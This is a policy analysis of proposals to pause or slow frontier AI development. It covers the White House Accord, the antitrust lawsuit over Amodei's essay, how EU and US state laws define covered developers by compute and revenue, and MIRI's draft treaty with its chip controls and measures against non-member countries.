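The effect of a waiting period also depends on which companies adopt it. If Anthropic sells a new model during its waiting period, a rival without such a rule could use the model for AI research before Anthropic does, unless the terms of sale prevent it. And if a rival is close behind and keeps racing, a delay on using new models may do more harm than good, as a much longer delay did in Gan's simulations.

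Separately, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This does restrict training, but only of one model at one company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, which Amodei says makes up for part of the delay. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, so the slowdown may have started from an unusually fast pace.

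OpenAI replied a few hours later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence could exceed that of humans, instead of a waiting period. The two largest supporters of a slowdown therefore proposed different scopes. The waiting period would limit how developers use new models, while OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable the models become.

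Amodei believes good practices can spread without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. He tells people who turn down other companies to join Anthropic to let those companies know which of its safety practices persuaded them. He says the companies take more interest in a practice after hearing this from a few people. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. The mechanism also works best on companies that compete for the same staff and customers, so it gives Anthropic less influence over a developer in Beijing. Amodei concluded that only a law could secure widespread compliance.

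### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The Accord's signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. None of this requires a pause, and a company could do all of it while training a model ten times the size of its last one. Some of the companies were already taking some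 of these measures, or had promised to.

Most of the leading American developers signed, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both train their own models, did not. No Chinese company signed, so the accord does not cover Moonshot AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Nvidia, whose chips many developers need, did sign, but the four measures concern a company's own models and do not limit which companies Nvidia may supply.

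The accord opens with a principle for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but only the signatories commit to the measures. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no procedure for admitting other companies and no definition of a frontier model. Other companies could presumably adopt the same controls without signing, but they have no duty to do so under the accord and lose nothing by staying out.

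On 3 December the government's AI task force met the same six companies and set dates for some of the work. Reuters lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting their controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

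These milestones make it easier to tell whether a signatory has done what it promised. They could also help prepare for a pause, since outside auditors would be useful for checking that a company had stopped. But an auditor who checks a company's controls might not look for undeclared training runs, and would have no view of developers that had not signed. The accord also does not address the race between developers. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that reducing the risks would require a change in that race, along with legal liability and regulation.

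### Why more members can mean more legal risk

A company that wants to join a real pause has to worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering what the companies hoped to achieve. Agreements to fix prices or restrict output usually fall into this group.

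Felstead argues that a court could see a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, since the labs would be promising one another to hold back new products. The companies would then lose without getting to argue that the pause made anyone safer. Holland & Knight also thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court has classified it that way.

The versions of coordinated pausing carry different antitrust risks. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because no company has agreed to anything. A signed agreement carries the most risk. Felstead considers the mutual auditor more defensible, since each company contracts separately with the auditor, but a failed test at one company would still reduce the output of another. A legal requirement largely removes the risk because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

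A pause works when labs promise to stop, notify one another, allow verification and punish defectors. These commitments also make the pause easier to prosecute, because they give a plaintiff good evidence of an agreement and its terms.

Widening the membership creates a similar conflict. Suppose two of ten equally good developers pause. Their customers can switch to the other eight, so the harm to competition is limited, but so is the safety benefit, because those eight can keep training. If all ten pause, no rival can continue the work or offer customers a better model. Including all ten stops leakage but makes the agreement look much more like a cartel. The number of developers who join matters if a court applies the rule of reason. Having few members is no defence under the per se rule, where an agreement between two competitors can be enough.

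Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because such competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks frontier AI might be different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had decided the point, and a mistake could mean years of litigation and triple damages.

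Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection for joint research. The White House Accord is closer to the second kind because it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. That probably makes it safer to sign, but it doesn't require any signatory to slow down.

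### The lawsuit over the September essay

A California court may have to decide how little a company must do to join an agreement to slow down. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, in which the plaintiffs say that the four companies formed their agreement mostly in public. Amodei proposed it, and within about an hour Musk shared the proposal with the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

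The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. No court has established any of this. Levine's account of these allegations does not mention Musk's company, SpaceXAI, so the case for including it seems to rest more on Musk's public endorsement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the case, which is not a finding that the company joined an agreement.

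The plaintiffs argue that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so customers who pay the same price for slower progress are being overcharged. They concede that any slowdown has not yet affected the products, since models take months to develop, but say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. That concession makes their claim for damages harder to prove. They are also asking the court to order the companies to end the alleged agreement, which would matter more for any future pause.

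They do not object to a company slowing down alone. On that view, Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful, but it would have been unlawful if Anthropic had postponed training in return for a promise from OpenAI to do the same. Yet a company is most likely to fall behind its competitors when it delays alone.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled discussions between the labs, and he asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* reports. Such a waiver would let the labs discuss a pause, but they might need wider protection to carry one out.

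Who grants the waiver also matters. A promise not to sue from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could presumably still go to court. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests they could use new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

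### Whether a slowdown protects the incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers with costs that only large, established companies can meet. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic can afford this after raising $81 billion on the stock market in November, but a start-up that had to buy the same service might not survive.

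The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the article, part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. This gives a competitor a reason to want a say in choosing the evaluators before it agrees to let them in, although it does not show that METR favours Anthropic.

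A slowdown that bound only the leaders would do little to protect them, because everyone else could catch up. The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders is more plausible if the rules also bind newcomers. If a law forbade anyone to train a model more capable than the best existing one, a newcomer might match the leaders and take customers by charging less, but it could not win them with a more capable model. The leaders would lose their technical advantage but gain some protection from being overtaken.

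Rules can spare most small companies regulatory costs by exempting developers below a threshold for compute or revenue, as some state laws already do. Amodei's September essay called for regulation of all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate, which would leave out a start-up that builds ordinary applications. Such exemptions do not help a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model, and an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training cannot simply exempt it. Xiaomi won a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter in less than a year, so a company that is small when the rules are written may not stay small for long.

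An exemption based on company size could therefore cause leakage, since investors could fund a new company with few staff and no revenue to train the model. An exemption based on what the company trains would prevent this, but it would also bring back evaluation costs for the newcomers that might challenge the incumbents, unless the government paid for the evaluators or ran the tests itself.

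## Laws that define who is covered by compute and revenue

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws that leave out AI developers considered too small to regulate. All four define the developers they cover by the compute that goes into a model, and the three states add a revenue test. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a model's capabilities instead. The laws impose safety duties, such as publishing risk assessments and reporting accidents, while cooperation with the order is voluntary. None of them requires a pause, but anyone drafting one would probably start from their legal definitions.

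### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the ones capable enough to do harm on a large scale. A model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

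The Act applies to foreign companies that put a model on the European market, and revenue is not part of the definition. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the lighter duties but not from those for systemic risk.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's role only if the change is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without taking on the developer's duties.

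### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety and followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has these definitions:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
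- A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The words "intends to use" would be valuable in a pause because the law would cover a training run from its first day, when the developer may have used only 1% of the compute it plans to use. The total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law covers a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on post-training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

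Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Before the act took effect, the state removed the rule on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New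 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this narrowed the group of large developers.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions match California's almost word for word, as do those in SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit.

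Some definitions and exemptions in these laws would matter more in a pause than they do now. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", which should stop several companies from splitting one large run among themselves. But the definition covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a pause that copied it would leave government laboratories free to train. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

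The laws are less clear about companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds another 10^25 of its own. The result appears to be a frontier model, since the original run counts towards the total. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. This company has used a tenth of that, so it probably isn't one. Illinois's definition leaves out the wording about the developer's own use, so a court there might decide otherwise.

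All three laws reach well beyond their states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". That wording does not cover a model that a foreign lab trains abroad and keeps for its own use, although this is the kind of project a pause would most need to cover.

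### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not use compute or revenue to define which models it covers. It tells federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

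A test of this kind covers a capable model however it was made, even if it is small, cheap to train or distilled. But because the threshold is classified, a company has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it. The company may choose not to ask, since the framework is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. A pause that relied on this definition could not stop a training run before it had produced a capable model, because the tests require a model to test.

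The table shows how each definition deals with the developers most likely to escape a pause.

| Law | Foreign developer | Newcomer with no revenue | Affiliates | Post-training compute | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it puts the model on the EU market | Yes | No revenue to add up | Counts | If the compute for the new model passes 10^25, or by designation |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if people in the state can use the model | Yes, with lighter duties | Their revenue counts | Counts | Only if the new model itself passes 10^26 |
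| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, with a link to the state | Yes, with lighter duties | Their revenue counts | Counts | Only if the new model itself passes 10^26 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with a link to the state | Yes, with lighter duties | Their revenue counts | Counts | Only if the new model itself passes 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if it volunteers | Only if it volunteers | No rule | Irrelevant | Yes, if capable enough and its developer volunteers |

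### Three developers and one pause

Imagine a pause that forbids covered developers to start new frontier training runs, and three developers that would like to carry on.

The incumbent has $20 billion in annual revenue and plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. It has sold nothing yet and plans a first run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The foreign lab distils a leading American model, uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and puts the weights online for anyone to download.

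| Whom the pause binds | Incumbent | Start-up | Foreign lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers, as the three states define them | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| All frontier developers, as the three states define them | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Developers above the EU's 10^25 FLOP | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| The same, plus models that the Commission designates | Stops | Stops | Stops if designated |

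The first version does not cover the start-up because its revenue is too low, and would not cover it for some time after it began selling. Suppose the pause starts in January 2027, and the start-up releases its model in January 2028 and takes in $50 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in November 2028. Because the test is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, the start-up becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029, after two years of training that the incumbent had to forgo.

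Under the affiliate rule, a start-up owned by the incumbent would have to stop, because the incumbent's revenue would count. But an affiliate is a company "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. An incumbent that bought a 20% stake in the start-up, rented it idle chips and agreed to license the finished model might not control the start-up in that sense.

New York's original spending test would have covered the start-up, but only after it had trained a frontier model. The start-up could therefore have finished its first run but would have had to stop before its second.

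The foreign lab uses too little compute to be a frontier developer in any of the three states, even if it belongs to a company as rich as the incumbent. A training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would put it over the European threshold but still under the American one. New York's original rule on distillation would have treated its model as a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the lab would still have had to meet the $100 million spending test. Designation by the Commission is currently the only way to cover the lab, and other people may have downloaded the weights by the time the Commission acts.

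### Whether a pause should have a revenue floor

California's legislators said they wanted a revenue floor so that the law would track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easier to check than compute, at least for companies that publish accounts. If a transparency law misses a small developer, the public merely learns less about that developer's models.

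A pause is different because developers it doesn't cover can overtake those it does. The start-up in the example is also not small. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and if it runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million. The compute threshold therefore already exempts nearly all small companies. Adding a revenue floor would mainly exempt well-funded companies with no customers.

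A revenue floor would also give the advantage to whichever start-up is least worried about the danger, because incumbents would have to stop training while start-ups below the floor could continue. The think tank IFP argues that policies on automated AI research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

The best argument for a revenue floor in a pause is that it would weaken the charge that the leading companies are protecting themselves. But much of the burden on newcomers comes from paperwork, and a ban on large training runs requires little paperwork from a company that isn't planning one. A pause could exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits and reports and still forbid them to start a run above the compute threshold.

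That would need enforcement the state laws lack. In New York, the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed also limits its penalties to large developers. A smaller frontier developer has duties under these laws but would face no such fine for ignoring them.

### How a criterion picks up newcomers

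A criterion covers new companies automatically, unlike a list of names. A company that starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in March becomes a frontier developer under California's law that month. Illinois's audit rule applies to a company from 2028 or from 90 days after it "first qualifies as a large frontier developer", whichever is later.

New York and Illinois define large developers by a criterion, but they will also publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a licence, and a pause could build on it by suspending new filings. However, the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company about to spend $140 million on a training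 run.

The list will contain only companies that come forward, and a criterion cannot identify a developer that conceals its compute. California recognises part of this problem by requiring its Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can predict their compute because they have to plan a training run in advance, but outsiders would find it hard to verify.

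### How the threshold ages

The figure of 10^26 is older than any of the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. At Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, the compute needed to match a given model after t months is

starting compute × 2^(−t/8)

By December 2026, 38 months after Biden's order, about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP could match what 10^26 could do in October 2023, which is below even the European threshold. The 95% interval for the halving time, five to 14 months, gives a range from 5 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25. These figures extrapolate from how well older models predict text, so they are only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities.

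A fixed threshold misses small models that would once have been at the frontier, and it also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers pass 10^26 with models that are far from the best. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026.

In a safety law, this mainly causes some misdirected paperwork, but in a pause it limits how long the cap can work. If the cap on new runs is a tenth of the compute used to train the best existing models, anyone could match those models in a little over two years while staying under the cap, like the outsider in Carlsmith's estimate. To keep the permitted capability constant, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall by about 65% a year, to 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two.

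### Who can change the number

The European Commission can amend the Act's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In the meantime, it can designate individual models.

The American states leave changes to the definitions to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. New York's new AI office will report every year from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029, and both can suggest changes to the law. The New York office can also write rules to implement the act, but that power doesn't mention the threshold, so it's doubtful that the office could change it.

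A yearly review would be slow for a pause. At the eight-month doubling rate, efficiency improves 2.8-fold in a year, so a cap that was right when set would be nearly three times too lenient a year later. If the legislature then took another year to act, the cap would be eight times too lenient.

California's reviewers are also supposed to keep the term "frontier model" attached to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That is a reason to raise the threshold while the leading developers keep building larger models, but it could mislead reviewers in a pause, when the threshold has to come down.

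A pause law could avoid the delay by lowering the cap on a fixed schedule, for instance by half every eight months, but the schedule could be wrong. If the true halving time is 14 months, then after two years the cap would be about 2.4 times stricter than necessary and would bind developers who posed no more danger than at the start. Letting an official correct the schedule would reduce that risk. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency can set a new threshold without a vote, but developers and the public cannot check a classified threshold.

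Congress could replace the state definitions with its own. In early June 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A discussion draft is a step short of a bill. A federal definition might shape the state laws even without overriding them, because California's reviewers have to follow such a definition as far as it fits the purposes of SB 53.

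Anthropic, which supported all three state laws, has published its own legislative proposal. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it would require independent testing of every model above a compute threshold and let the government block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Blocking a release would not stop a company from training the model or using it internally, so a pause agreement would have to apply the same threshold at the start of a training run.

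## Draft treaties and the countries that stay outside

American and European laws apply to a foreign developer only if it has some link to their territory, usually customers there. A treaty could also cover a developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally, if the developer's own government joins. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

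The draft is meant to stop anyone in the world from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines in practice as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, other countries would join over time, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that their numbers are best guesses.

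### What the draft forbids

The draft sets three limits on training:

- No training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and agree in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- No post-training run may use more than 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

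The first limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these have open weights, so nobody can take them back, but a limit on post-training can prevent large improvements to them. In the earlier example, the EU's guidelines let a company use a hundred times as much compute to modify a model before the company took on new duties.

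These limits apply to an activity, regardless of the developer's revenue or whether it is a company, a university or an army. If their countries had joined, the incumbent, the start-up and the foreign lab in the earlier example would all have to stop, because even the lab's distilled model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

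The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let developers make more capable models without exceeding the limits. Member governments must not assist prohibited research by funding it, hosting it, teaching it, publishing it or supplying chips for it. This rule is meant to cover projects spread over several countries. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third, each of those countries that is a member must stop the part that takes place on its soil.

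### Why the limit on chips is so low

Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they work together over a network, so owners could not avoid the rule by splitting up a data centre. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need permission to move them.

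The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their maximum speed. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of satellite detection.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | No |
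| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | No, it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |

The largest cluster allowed without inspection would take two years to complete a forbidden training run, which is probably too slow to be worthwhile. The post-training limit is easier to break. Someone with 16 H100s and a strong open-weight model could exceed it in under three months without owning enough chips to require inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the limit on uninspected clusters might have to fall to eight chips.

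### What non-members would face

MIRI describes in a separate post how the coalition would treat countries that stay outside it. The measures range from inducements to military force, and some are in the post but not in the draft's articles.

The main inducement to join is access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses of AI. Poorer countries would also get technical assistance and help with costs. The draft's articles promise none of this, although Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible inducement. Shared compute may not attract many countries, because the draft would let non-members rent chips in member countries as long as inspectors monitored their use. A country that only wanted to run existing models could do so without joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban such rentals if necessary. A ban would make membership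 more valuable but would also give outsiders a stronger reason to acquire their own chips, which nobody would be monitoring.

The post also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-member countries, similar to the trade measures in the ozone treaty. The bans would stop foreign companies from undercutting competitors that bear the costs of the agreement. They would affect companies that want to sell their models in member countries, but not military laboratories, which have no exports to lose.

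Under the draft treaty, the coalition would normally block sales of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to non-members. Sales of other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in modern phones and laptops, would also need authorisation. Members could usually buy AI chips, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment. Without that requirement, a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

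The rules on researchers are less clear. MIRI interprets the ban on assistance as applying to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to do prohibited work would risk arrest, but the article itself requires governments to stop prohibited research within their jurisdiction. Each government would have to pass a law covering its citizens abroad, and could enforce it only if they came home or another country handed them over. Citizens of a non-member country could continue this research unless they had ties to a member country.

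Paying researchers to stay may work better. MIRI proposes funded positions in safer research, which would also make former AI developers more expensive for other countries to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent. The number of researchers is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

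If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. After that they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and members could not use them to change a regime or take territory. A single member could act without asking the others, though the coalition's Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

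A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice. During that year it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or move them abroad under the Council's control. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these conditions in earlier treaties.

### Whether a partial coalition is enough

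MIRI admits that without global coverage, a pause "cannot fully eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. One careless project in a non-member country could cause such a catastrophe even if every member kept to the pause. Partial adoption might make matters worse for a time, because the most cautious countries would slow down while the reckless ones continued.

Outsiders would create problems even if they never came close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and could secretly move forbidden research to outsiders' territory. Companies in countries that had not yet joined would lobby their governments to stay out. Monitoring would cost most at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. The draft partly addresses this by charging the coalition's regular budget to the members of the Executive Council, initially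 the United States and China. Every member would still have to run a national agency to enforce the research ban.

MIRI argues that a partial coalition can still work if it controls chips, because it can then deter, detect and disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. Whether it can do so depends on which countries join, how many chips are already outside the coalition, and how long developers continue to need large numbers of chips.

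### The countries that have to join first

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. A lasting pause therefore needs both countries as founding members and enforcement in other countries.

The coalition would also need the countries that supply the chips. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, while the makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean and American. It is hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it doesn't belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation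 Treaty (NPT).

MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined the agreement, it would be "virtually impossible" for a country outside it to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The claim would be much weaker if China stayed out, because China is already building its own chip supply chain.

The draft would restrict supplier countries' research into better chips and better ways of making them, which their companies depend on, and the Council could cap how many AI chips they produce. A cap would help with the problem in Gan's model, where a pause between two countries breaks down as their stocks of chips grow. But the suppliers might have no vote on it, because the Council begins with only the United States and China. The Council can also amend the whole treaty, while other treaty members can only make recommendations. The Netherlands could leave if it objected to an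 amendment, but it would first have to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment.

The Council could admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", such as these suppliers. But each new member would gain a veto, and Scher and colleagues want a small Council so that it can act quickly. The veto also applies to surprise inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The two could then rely on their intelligence services, as the draft expects them to, but a small member would largely have to trust both countries.

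### Chips that are already outside

Chip controls work best on chips that have not been made yet. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million existing chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of them to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. These figures classify chips by owner rather than location, so the coalition cannot use them to determine how many are in countries that might refuse to join.

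The draft's 120-day deadline would not apply to those countries. MIRI expects these countries' stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but this could take a long time to matter. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. If nine out of ten chips failed, the remaining 10,000 could still do it in four months. A government that planned to stay out would also have good reason to buy as many chips as it could before the treaty took effect.

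Remote licensing could give the coalition some control over chips after selling them. The Compute Pause Button, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, includes offline licensing, and Scher and colleagues describe a version in which chips stop working unless several governments renew their licence. If these licensing locks were secure, members could supply chips to a hesitant country and later switch them off. Existing chips do not have such locks, and Scher and colleagues think secure ones may take two to five years to develop.

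### If outsiders improve the algorithms

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, then in four years 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP will be enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in nine days. The coalition would then have to inspect clusters far too small to find, and eventually home computers. This is why the draft restricts research as well as training.

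Researchers in non-member countries could still make progress on algorithms. MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute. This is plausible, since testing new algorithms takes compute and researchers in member countries would no longer publish theirs. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery outside the coalition might come with little warning.

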